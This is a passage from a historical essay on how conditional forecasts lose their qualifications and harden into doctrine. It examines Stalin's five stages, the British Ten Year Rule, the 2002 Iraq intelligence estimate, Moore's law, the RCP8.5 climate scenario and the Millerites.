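The Bolsheviks also had a condition, much the same as the one in the 1882 preface. They expected their revolution to set off others in the West, and thought they would need the help. By the mid-1920s those revolutions had failed or never begun. Engels had written that without a workers' victory in the West, Russia could "never achieve a socialist transformation", but Stalin announced that the Soviet Union could build socialism alone. He kept the conclusion after its condition had failed, which is a worse error than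 ordinary detachment, where the condition is merely unproven. In 1926 he defended the new position by asserting that Marx and Engels couldn't have known about the uneven development of different countries, although Marx's reply to Zasulich had been in print for two years.

M.S. gives an unusually clear account of how doubt became risky. In 1922, the Communist International published a new edition of Trotsky's early work while Lenin was still alive, and nobody thought it needed a warning. Soon afterwards it became "first the fashion and then the obligation" to say that Trotsky's theory contradicted Lenin's. A follower of Trotsky might exaggerate this change, but the 1922 edition existed, and by the end of the decade Stalin had expelled Trotsky from the country.

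### The five stages of 1938

In *Dialectical and Historical Materialism* (1938), Stalin described his subject as "the world outlook of the Marxist-Leninist party" and listed five main types of economic relations known to history (primitive communal, slave, feudal, capitalist and socialist). Marx's 1859 list, offered only "in broad outlines", included an "Asiatic" type that Stalin left out. Strictly read, Stalin's list is a classification, not a claim that every country must go through all five types, but Soviet teachers presented it as the normal course of history. A British communist party's edition of Stalin's text opens by calling it every active member's duty to know these principles.

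The five stages shaped what students learned and what historians could publish, but the Soviet government made exceptions in its policy. Lenin had told the Communist International in 1920 that backward countries could skip capitalism with the help of more advanced ones, and Soviet officials applied this to Mongolia.

Penalties for dissent were extreme by then, but they are hard to connect with this doctrine. The police arrested Riazanov, who had published Marx's drafts, in 1931 and shot him in 1938, but the charges concerned alleged links with Mensheviks. *Marx on Russia* describes a closer case, the economist Alexander Chayanov, who argued for a socialism of rural cooperatives on grounds similar to Marx's in the drafts. The state executed him in 1937. Because people could be killed for so many kinds of deviation, we can infer little from historians' silence about what they believed.

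The five tests give different results for the three main settings:

| Test | Germany, 1891–1903 | Mensheviks, to 1917 | Soviet Union, 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the original have qualifications? | No, for Western Europe | Yes: a scope limit and an "if" | Yes |
| Did adherents drop them? | There was little to drop | Yes, though some gave reasons | Yes |
| Did doubters pay? | Formal censure | Accusations of populism | Prison or death, for dissent in general |
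| Did the claim survive contrary evidence? | Officially | Mostly | Yes, with unstated exceptions |
| Did action depend on it? | Only in part | Yes, including whether to take power | Teaching more than policy |

The Menshevik case comes closest to hardening as defined here, although its penalties were mostly social. The German party also had a doctrine, but that doctrine left out few of Marx's qualifications because he had made few about Germany.

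### Was the prophecy Marx's own?

Marx was Popper's main example of historical prophecy, and the German case is consistent with Popper's criticism of it. Popper's critics reply that Marx only identified tendencies. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions this objection but sets it aside. It argues instead that Popper's case against predicting history fails because we might know one thing about the future, such as that capitalism will end, even if we can't foresee most of it.

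Marx's letters only partly support the critics. In September 1877, about two months before he drafted his attack on general theories of history, he told a friend in New Jersey, "This time the revolution will begin in the East". He thought that Turkey's victories over Russia had brought the revolution years closer. When Russia won the war a few months later, Marx wrote that the revolution was delayed but that everything needed for it was still present. In 1879 he told the French socialist Jules Guesde that he was "convinced" it would start in Russia. These predictions are unconditional, and Marx kept to the first even after Turkey's defeat removed his immediate reason for it. But they are private judgements about one country's politics, and he didn't derive them from a law that every nation must obey. Popper seems to be right that Marx made prophecies, but Marx didn't defend a universal sequence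 of stages after the mid-1870s.

Derek Sayer and Philip Corrigan hold that Marx's late writings only clarify how he had always meant people to read *Capital*. If they are right, his followers misread the forecast as universal. The 1867 preface supports them in that it addresses German readers. But it also refers to the normal phases of "a society" in general, and Marx wouldn't have needed to add "Western Europe" to the French edition if it had already been clear that the forecast applied only there.

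Teodor Shanin, who edited a 1983 collection on the subject, thought that Marx moved away from the determinism of *Capital* as he learned about Russia, and Wada agreed. The historian James White accused Marx of imposing a new interpretation on the book after the fact. The change of wording between editions fits this reading best, as does Marx's decision to cite the French edition rather than the German one when he told Zasulich that he had "expressly" limited his claim. Anderson notes that Marx never acknowledged any change, and interprets the differences as new elements within a continuous body of thought.

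The most likely account combines these readings. In 1867 Marx left the scope of his forecast open, perhaps without having thought much about it. In the 1870s he narrowed it and presented the narrower version as what he had meant all along. His followers then had both versions and mostly taught the broader one. On this view Marx bears some responsibility for the doctrine, because they could overlook a changed phrase in a translation more easily than a frank correction.

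Plekhanov quoted the 1882 preface in 1883, and Engels reprinted it in the German *Manifesto* of 1890 and quoted it again in 1894, so Anderson goes too far in saying that it was "almost completely forgotten". Marxists taught the fixed sequence even though the preface's "if" stayed in print in one of the movement's most widely read books. In the retelling experiments, by contrast, qualifications disappeared because speakers didn't pass them on.

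Later readers have also altered the qualifications, in whichever direction suited them. *Marx on Russia* argues that Marx denied having a predictive theory, but it quotes the first draft of his letter to Zasulich as if it were the much shorter, more guarded version he sent. The Bolshevik Anatoly Lunacharsky, quoted in an editor's introduction to Engels's essay, joked in 1928 that the Mensheviks had puzzled over the 1877 letter until they decided Marx wasn't serious. Lunacharsky himself summarised Marx as saying that the moment had passed and Russia had "irrevocably" entered on capitalism. Marx had written only that Russia would miss its chance *if* it carried on as before.

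## The British Ten Year Rule and the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Historians still argue about when Marx's forecast lost its qualifications, partly because the people who changed it were spread across several countries and half a century. The Ten Year Rule, which guided British defence spending between the world wars, is easier to trace because Cabinet minutes show who proposed the crucial change of wording and in which weeks ministers considered it.

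In August 1919, nine months after the First World War ended, the Cabinet told the armed services to revise their spending estimates for the coming year. They were to assume that the British Empire would not be "engaged in any great war during the next ten years", and that they would need no expeditionary force for one. *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009) explains that the aim was to help the Chancellor of the Exchequer balance the budget. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, government debt had risen from about 25% of national income to about 135%. Interest on it cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, up from about £20 million in 1913.

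The rule began as a fairly careful planning assumption. It had an end date, August 1929, and ministers wanted the services to be able to expand their trained units in an emergency. The assumption turned out to be correct, since no great war began in those ten years.

For some time, governments kept the rule's original end date. In March 1923 an MP, Commander Bellairs, asked whether the services were still assuming no great war "for 10 years from 1919", and the prime minister confirmed that they were (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1923). Less than six and a half years of that period remained. By February 1924, when Bellairs asked again, a new government had kept the assumption without a fresh decision. Its prime minister replied that ministers had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction" (Hansard, 1924).

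### The change of July 1928

Winston Churchill became Chancellor in 1924 and wanted savings so that he could cut income tax. In June 1928 he sent the Cabinet a memorandum on the navy's estimates, proposing that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, first settle the general assumptions behind all war preparations. A sub-committee would then take up his dispute with the Admiralty. The minute in the Cabinet's *The Basis of Navy Estimates* (1928) records that the minister for the navy wanted the full Committee to discuss the details first, but Churchill preferred his own plan. His order suited the Treasury because the Admiralty would have to argue for its ships after the Committee had decided how likely a war was.

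The Committee made its recommendations on 5 July, and they came before the Cabinet on 18 July. The minute in the Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) lists three:

- The services should prepare their estimates on the assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years".
- The Committee should review this assumption every year, no later than June, and its secretary should remind the prime minister when the time came.
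- Any government department that thought changed circumstances had made the assumption doubtful had a duty to ask for a review at any other time. The government of any Dominion, such as Canada or Australia, had a right to do the same.

The ten-year period therefore restarted every day, though the assumption was reviewed annually. Postan (1952), in the official history *British War Production*, reports that this formula applied from July 1928 until March 1932, and that the assumption had previously varied somewhat from year to year and between services.

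The new wording made a large difference to anyone deciding when to rearm. Suppose the navy needs five years to prepare for a major war. Under the 1919 wording, no such war would come before August 1929, so the navy should start preparing in August 1924. Under the 1928 wording, the earliest possible war is always ten years away, so the date to start preparing stays five years away however long the navy waits.

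Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected when the Committee discussed the proposal in July 1928. He argued that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years, and that it would be dangerous to suggest that Britain could safely be nine and a half years away from being prepared. The Committee recommended the formula anyway.

The change also moved the burden of proof. Under the 1919 wording, the period assumed safe shrank every year, and a minister who wanted to restore it to ten years had to persuade colleagues. After July 1928, the ten years renewed automatically unless someone objected, and anyone who wanted a shorter period had to justify it. Formally, a department only had to doubt the assumption to challenge it. But it would be hard to find evidence in 1928 of a war in 1936, and a department that raised the alarm would normally also be asking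 for money, which gave the Treasury a reason to discount its warning.

Churchill seems to have believed the assumption as well as finding it convenient. In January 1925 he said he expected a "long peace", and an article from the International Churchill Society (2012) quotes his view as Chancellor that there wasn't the "slightest chance" of war with Japan in his lifetime. Japan attacked British territory in December 1941, when he was prime minister. Such an assumption can be used without anyone believing it, but it can be difficult to challenge if the minister who benefits from it also believes it.

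Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, so the formula was false from 3 September 1929 onwards. It stayed in force for another two and a half years, through the reviews due in 1930 and 1931. But in 1929 the Nazis were a minor party that had won under 3% of the vote at the previous German election, and a reviewer who predicted a war with Germany in ten years would have been guessing.

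Japan's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 and its attack on Shanghai the following January led the Cabinet to drop the rule in March 1932. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, had already been complaining about the assumption and pressed harder after the attacks. Ministers added that the decision must not justify "an expanding expenditure by the Defence Services" without regard to the state of the economy, which was then in a deep slump.

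### How much the rule mattered

The army's chief, Field Marshal Sir George Milne, was certain in 1931 that the rule had done harm. N. H. Gibbs summarises his complaint in a passage of the official history transcribed by the forum user NOMISYRRUC. Military advisers had accepted cuts ten years earlier because the Cabinet thought a major war unlikely for ten years. As a result, Britain could mobilise only two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades in the first three months of a war, compared with six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in three weeks in 1914. Milne was asking for money, but the comparison is still striking. Gibbs wondered whether any government would really get ten years' warning.

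In the introduction to the same volume of *Grand Strategy*, Gibbs gives three reasons why the services' plans from the 1920s were still incomplete in 1933: the Ten Year Rule, the assumptions about foreign policy that had made the rule acceptable, and a shortage of money, which the Depression made worse.

Later historians have argued that the rule mattered even less. In the mid-1980s John Ferris showed that the Treasury's power to cut military budgets in the early 1920s was limited, and that the rule had little effect before 1924. Christopher Bell accepts this and argues that even in the later 1920s the rule had less effect than historians had generally thought. He also defends Churchill against the charge of having created the weaknesses he later denounced. Churchill supported the rule in 1919, when he was the minister for both the army and the air force, but Bell denies that he instigated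 it and argues that he can't be held responsible for its effects after he left the Treasury in 1929.

Early budgets fit Ferris's account. In November 1919 the Chancellor forecast that the three services would cost a total of £135 million in a normal year, assuming that nobody would be preparing for a major war before 1929. The following March, the estimates for 1920–21 came to £84 million for the navy and £125 million for the army. Some of this was presumably the cost of winding down from the war, but the new rule hadn't held spending to the forecast.

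Postan's figures for weapons and military stores begin a few years later:

| Year to 31 March | Navy (£m) | Air force (£m) | Army (£m) | Approximate total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| 1926 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 23.9 |
| 1928 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 25.7 |
| 1929 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| 1931 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| 1933 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 20.1 |

The totals are rough because each service calculated its spending differently, but Postan thought adding them gave an error of less than 5%. Spending on arms rose by about a third between 1924 and 1928, while the original rule was in force. In 1923 the government had decided to expand the home air force to 52 squadrons, but it didn't provide enough money, and the force still had only 42 at the beginning of 1934.

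Spending fell after 1928, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the fall to the new formula. The services first prepared estimates under it for the year to March 1930, when the navy spent £14.4 million, only slightly less than the year before. The big drop came the following year. By then Churchill had left office, the slump had begun, and Britain had signed a naval treaty that limited its fleet. Over Churchill's five years as Chancellor, the total defence budget fell modestly, from around 3% of national income to 2.7%.

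Removing the rule didn't quickly raise spending either. Postan's next chapter, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, gives the cost of equipping the services, calculated on a different basis, as £37.2 million in the year to March 1934 and £42.6 million the year after. It reached £273.1 million only in the year to March 1939. The Treasury kept limiting the services' spending until 1938, now because it thought heavy spending would weaken the economy Britain would need in a long war, rather than because war was far off. If the Treasury could hold spending down for six years without the rule, it probably could have done much the same before 1932.

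Bell therefore seems right that people have exaggerated the rule's effect on budgets, and Gibbs's three causes are consistent with this. The 1928 change still matters, and Bell himself thinks it strengthened the Treasury's position. I would also hesitate to clear Churchill entirely of responsibility for what happened after 1929. His successors could have ended the rule at any annual review, but he had secured a version that continued if they did nothing.

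The rule also has defenders. About a decade after the Cold War, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* argued for an American version because forces kept ready for current enemies may not suit future ones. British experience gives this some support. Aircraft bought in 1928 would have been of little use in 1940, and in 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff didn't want to fill its squadrons with existing aircraft because much better ones, including the Spitfire, were in development.

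Factories and skilled workers were harder to replace. The state arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. There were at least four large private arms firms in 1913, but only one was left by 1934. Westland, an aircraft company, tried to survive by making steel beer barrels. The cabinet could cancel its assumption quickly, but by the time it did so in 1932, much of the industry needed to rearm had gone.

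By the tests for hardening, the rule was a planning assumption that outlived its justification, not quite a doctrine. It lost its end date, and budgets depended on it. But people doubted it openly without any obvious personal penalty, and ministers dropped it within about six months of the invasion of Manchuria. Its terms also stayed on file throughout, as one would expect if planners had settled on it to avoid repeated arguments.

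### The American estimate of October 2002

American intelligence agencies dropped qualifications from their findings much faster in October 2002, when Congress was considering whether to authorise war against Iraq. They produced a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the agencies, on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most of it assessed what Iraq already had, but it included a few forecasts, some of them conditional.

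The agencies completed a classified text and released a public version within days. Ordinary readers couldn't compare the two until July 2003, when the White House released excerpts of the classified one, including *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints these with the words missing from the public version marked. The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), differs in several ways:

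| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Limits of the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Chemical agents | Renewed production of four named agents | Renewed production, "probably including" the same four |
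| Nuclear weapon, if Iraq gets the material abroad | Possible in "several months to a year" | Possible "within a year" |
| Revived nuclear programme | The view of "most agencies", with a named dissent | The view of "most analysts" |
| Purpose of drone aircraft | Probably biological attack, with a named dissent | Probably biological attack, in the view of "most analysts" |
| Attack on the United States | Probable if Iraq feared an attack that threatened the regime | Not mentioned |
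| Confidence levels | High, moderate or low for eight judgments | None |

The change in the second row is perhaps the most misleading. In the classified text, analysts admitted that they didn't know many important things, while the public key judgments mention only Iraqi concealment. The public version does later describe specific information as "yet to be uncovered", but that wording implies that there was something to uncover.

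Some of the changes made the claims sound less certain. The public version added "probably" to the claim about chemical agents and "most analysts believe" to the one about drones, although readers couldn't tell who disagreed. It also kept the "if" about nuclear material in the nuclear forecast, while dropping the confidence levels. The retelling experiments left open whether people keep conditions better than statements of confidence. One document can't settle that question, especially as this one lost another condition along with its whole forecast.

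In the 2002 estimate, the agencies thought that Iraq was, for the time being, stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. They had low confidence in their judgment about such attacks. Still, a reader deciding whether to support an invasion would have wanted to know that the main danger to American territory might depend on the invasion itself. Congress authorised the use of force about a week after the public version of the estimate appeared.

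### The missing dissents

The dissents came largely from people with relevant technical knowledge. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and treated this as compelling evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Department of Energy concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, although their department agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme.

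The State Department's intelligence bureau went further. It accepted that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to get related capabilities, but didn't find the evidence for a full programme compelling. It thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets, citing the quantities Iraq wanted, the way Iraqis had tested the tubes and how little they did to keep the purchases secret. It also declined to predict when Iraq could have a nuclear weapon.

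The US Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance dissented on the drones, whose small size he thought suggested reconnaissance. These dissents fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, since specialists who knew the technology doubted claims that other agencies were ready to use. Replacing "agencies" with "analysts" concealed this, because a reader would naturally imagine a few unconvinced individuals rather than the department with the most expertise on centrifuges.

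Even readers of the classified text could miss a dissent. On page 24, the estimate said that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake", a refined form of uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about uranium from Africa "highly dubious", but its objection appeared in an annex on page 84.

*Blinders, Blunders, and Wars* (Gompert, Binnendijk and Lin, 2014), a study of strategic mistakes published by the research organisation RAND, found that qualifications had also disappeared earlier, inside the intelligence agencies. Graeber and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the Estimate contained several qualifiers that its executive summary left out. People also treated the draft's conclusions "increasingly definitively" as it moved up the chain of command. The classified key judgments look cautious beside the public version, but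 they may therefore already have been firmer than the analysis they were based on.

Restoring every caveat would not have corrected the Estimate's most important error, because the agencies had stated with high confidence, even in the classified text, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of either and no active nuclear weapons programme. The lost qualifications mattered more for the nuclear claim. The full text included a serious disagreement about it, and the agencies had only moderate confidence that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

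British ministers deliberately removed the Ten Year Rule's end date, in a written decision that anyone in government could look up. The American agencies, by contrast, never decided that their doubts no longer applied, but left many of them out when they wrote for busier or less expert readers. Keeping an end date would have forced British ministers to defend the assumption each time they wanted to extend it. An end date on the American estimate would have done little for members of Congress, who voted within days and needed to see the dissents next to the claims.

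A review before the invasion could still have helped, because United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the war began four months later. Under the British rule of 1928, any department that thought circumstances had made the assumption doubtful had to ask for a review. The Estimate's key judgments contained no similar instruction.

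## Forecasts that were fulfilled, corrected or given conditions later

Historians write about forecasts like the Ten Year Rule and the doctrine of historical stages because something went wrong with them. We can learn from such cases how hardening happens, but not how common it is. Someone who picks five forecasts because they hardened will find that five out of five hardened, whether the rate among all forecasts is 90% or 1%. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list conditional forecasts as they are made and follow every one, including those soon forgotten.

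Famous forecasts with other outcomes don't solve this problem, since people remember them for being unusually accurate or inaccurate. But they can still show whether a forecast that has lost its qualifications is bound to become doctrine. Moore's law lost most of its qualifications and largely came true anyway. Climate researchers retired the emissions scenario RCP8.5 after years of argument over what to call it. After Christ failed to return in 1844, some who had expected him founded a church that later taught that certain prophecies had always been conditional.

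### Moore's law

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until the chip becomes so complex that losses from defects outweigh the savings. In 1965 components were cheapest on chips that held about 50 of them. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected this to continue in the short term. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason why the rate wouldn't stay nearly constant "for at least ten years". He forecast 65,000 components by 1975, which matches ten doublings from 64 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536).

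Moore limited his forecast to a set period and stated it with mild confidence. It applied only to the number of components that gives the lowest cost per component, which may be well below the largest number that anyone can build. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) analysed the causes of the trend when the ten years were up. Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, estimated that chips had become about 65,000 times more complex since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which had filled wasted space. Moore thought design could add another factor of four at most, because little wasted space was left, and he expected doubling to slow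 to about every two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since the 640-fold increase from larger chips and finer lines over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

Moore published this revision before growth had visibly slowed, so it was a new prediction that could fail, and it partly did. Mollick (2006), a history of the law based partly on interviews with Moore, explains that Moore was counting on a new kind of memory chip that turned out to be too sensitive to natural background radiation. Growth slowed almost immediately instead of over five years. He had the new rate about right, but chips had fewer components than he had predicted.

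Other people dropped the qualifications. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at both companies, reused Moore's graph in articles for *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had labelled it as showing "complex integrated circuits" and had left out chips that were far from the limit of what was possible, so the graph had no points for 1965 to 1968. Noyce's label in *Science* referred only to circuit complexity. Readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth and couldn't know that chips had been left out. Mollick thinks these articles fixed the popular idea of an exact law, though he admits his evidence is circumstantial. Noyce was as close to the technology as anyone, so his case doesn't fit well with MacKenzie's certainty trough.

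The name "Moore's law" has since covered several different claims:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024 times |
| Moore, 1975, for the 1980s | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32 times |
| Popular version, 1990s | Chip performance | 18 months | About 100 times |
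| Mollick's measurement, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | 26 months | About 25 times |

None of the authors Mollick asked could trace the popular 18-month figure for Moore's law to its source. He argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people replaced it with a new version whenever the industry changed, then remembered all the versions as one prediction. But flexible wording does not fully explain how steady the later pace was. A single 26-month cycle fitted memory chips for almost two decades.

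### Forecasts that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Moore's law may have worked similarly. Suppose every chip maker tries to release its next product when it expects its rivals to release theirs. If they all expect two years, they will all spend enough to be ready by then, and the forecast will be right. If they had all expected three years, that forecast might have come true too.

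Mollick describes how international competition kept companies to the pace in the early 1980s. American companies developing 64K memory chips tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for such chips, so a company could lose by being too ambitious as well as by being slow.

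This doesn't show that the forecast caused the progress, since companies would have raced each other without it. The forecast almost certainly wasn't self-fulfilling in its first ten years. Moore later said of 1975 that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his prediction. By the mid-1980s people in the industry closely identified the industry's pace with Moore's law, and from then on companies could at least use the forecast to judge what to expect from each other.

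This coordination became official when the American industry published its first roadmap in 1992. An international version followed. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) describes a joint effort by Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States to identify obstacles early enough for companies and researchers to solve them together. The roadmap tables gave technical targets for each year and showed uncertainty more clearly than most forecasts that become plans, marking in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. A supplier of lenses or chemicals could therefore see several years ahead what chip makers would need and how doubtful it was.

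The association announced in July 2016 that this edition would be the last. The report forecast that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical by 2021. MIT Technology Review took this as an acknowledgement that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt", while HPCwire noted that the executive summary insisted that the law would continue and criticised the media for repeatedly announcing its end. Both could cite the same report because MIT Technology Review was writing about shrinking transistors and HPCwire about the law in a broader sense. Moore's original version was about cost, so the economic limit was the part of the report most relevant to it. Since 2021, chip makers have continued to fit more transistors onto chips, though more slowly and at greater expense. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020) belongs to a successor series that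 continues.

Moore's law met some of the tests for hardening, because it lost its scope limit and time horizon and a great deal of money depended on it. But people predicted its end every few years without suffering for it, and companies suffered for falling behind their competitors rather than for doubting the forecast.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. In Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, the argument is that a high estimate of a disaster's probability may lead people to take precautions that make the estimate wrong. Suppose forecasters announce that a town has a probability p of flooding, and that the more worried the residents are, the more defences they build. The true probability after the announcement might then be:

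f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the forecasters announce 60%, the residents build so much that the true figure drops to 30%. If they announce 10%, hardly anyone acts and the true figure is 55%. A reader of the essay pointed out that some forecast must remain correct after people react to it, as long as the true figure changes continuously with the announced one, so this isn't a real paradox. Here that forecast is 40%, the solution of p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

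To find that number, forecasters would need to know how the residents will react, and they usually don't. The essay recommends a conditional forecast instead, such as "60% if nobody builds defences". This stays true whatever the residents do, but they need to hear the condition as well as the number. If newspapers report only a 60% chance of flooding, and the town then builds defences and no flood comes, the forecasters will appear to have been wrong.

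### RCP8.5

Something similar happened to a climate scenario. Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, but nobody can predict that for a whole century, so they use a small set of standard scenarios. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described the one with the highest emissions. That scenario assumed a large population, fairly slow income growth, modest improvements in technology and energy efficiency, and no climate policy. The 8.5 is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre. Annual carbon dioxide emissions would roughly triple by the end of the century, and coal use would grow fivefold.

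According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, RCP8.5's developers meant it to represent about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, and attached "no likelihood or preference" to any scenario in the set. About nine in ten of those no-policy scenarios therefore had lower emissions, but that doesn't mean the world had a 10% chance of higher ones, because researchers choose which scenarios to run rather than drawing them at random from possible futures.

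RCP8.5 was therefore conditional on the absence of climate policy, and was at the high end even then. Yet scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual", as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) noted. Carbon Brief blames poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. That probably explains much of the confusion, but the modellers also contributed to it. Kummer (2015), writing on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes their own paper, which described RCP8.5 as "a relatively conservative business as usual case".

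Energy modellers can use "business as usual" to mean a world without new climate policies, whatever else happens in it, but almost everyone else takes it to mean what will happen if we carry on as we are. A reader who took it the second way would miss both the condition and the warning that the scenario was an extreme case, even though the wording had not changed.

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to burn as much as RCP8.5 required. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst case, as the most likely outcome, though they didn't ask modellers to stop studying extreme warming. Clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so RCP8.5 was getting less plausible every year.

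Some replies disputed more than others. The climate scientist Michael Mann wrote a rebuttal the same day, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He objected that similar earlier work by Hausfather put likely warming at only 3°C, whereas people had typically cited 3–5°C based on earlier projections. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought that doing so was "just not very substantive".

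Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 most directly, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in the scenario, and argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match for total emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that two lower scenarios from the newer set matched near-term totals much better than the new version of RCP8.5 did. Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 was "neither problematic nor misleading".

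A scenario can closely match past cumulative emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100. If two scenarios start from the same emissions and grow at 2% and 1% a year, their cumulative totals differ by only about 7% after 15 years. After 95 years, annual emissions in the first are more than two and a half times those in the second. Schwalm and colleagues had a stronger case for users who plan only a few decades ahead, such as someone designing a drain, because the scenarios differ less over that period.

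The people who design the scenarios revised them after several rounds of consultation that began in 2023. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios that will inform the next report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. In their new High scenario, countries roll back existing policies, and emissions are "as high as plausible". In 2100, annual emissions at the top of the new range are about a third above today's.

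The designers call this judgment of plausibility subjective and give no probabilities, though they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They also judge the scenarios plausible on the assumption that climate change does no damage to economies or ecosystems. Researchers need that assumption to add the damage later without counting it twice, but the designers acknowledge that it matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

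People dropped these qualifications within weeks. On 17 May 2026 President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 was a conditional scenario, and the designers had written that such emissions *have become* implausible, partly because of climate policy. A condition that no longer holds doesn't show that the original "if A, then B" was false.

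Scientists also disagree about whether such emissions were ever plausible. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, accept that a tripling of emissions may never have been plausible, even in 2011, but think that a doubling was possible and that the world has since moved away from it. They estimate the progress made by comparing the new Medium scenario, which leads to about 2.8°C of warming in 2100, with two starting points. Policy and technology have cut expected warming by 1.7°C if the world had been heading for RCP8.5, but by about 0.7°C if it had been heading for the average no-policy scenario. Treating RCP8.5 as business as usual, which at first exaggerated the danger, would therefore now overstate progress by 1°C.

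Its retirement doesn't rule out very high temperatures either. The central estimate for the High scenario is about 3.3°C in 2100, but the range extends to 4.4°C because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. By 2150, warming in that scenario roughly matches warming under the old RCP8.5. Harvey (2026) reports in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* that the designers also retired the old best case, because the most ambitious climate target can no longer be met.

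RCP8.5 was probably never a doctrine. Some researchers strongly defended the label, but critics published in leading journals, and the scenario designers adopted the critics' conclusion and cited them by name. Still, the new scenarios came nine years after the paper on coal, and by then many studies of climate damage had used RCP8.5.

### The Millerites and the later "if"

William Miller's followers could check his forecast much sooner than anyone could check RCP8.5 against the year 2100. Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, based his forecast on a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto two thousand and three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." He took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean Christ's return to purify the earth. He counted from a Persian king's decree in 457 BC and arrived at about 1843.

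Miller was cautious about the exact date of Christ's return. The title of his published lectures gave it as "about the year 1843", and when pressed he gave a period of twelve months ending in March 1844. After it passed, he publicly confessed his error but still believed the return was near. That summer another preacher, Samuel Snow, argued for 22 October 1844, and tens of thousands of people may have accepted this date. Some left their crops in the fields. Miller did not accept the date until about two weeks before the day. His followers hardened his teaching while he was alive, and he then joined them, whereas Weber's theory leads us to expect heirs to do this after a founder's death.

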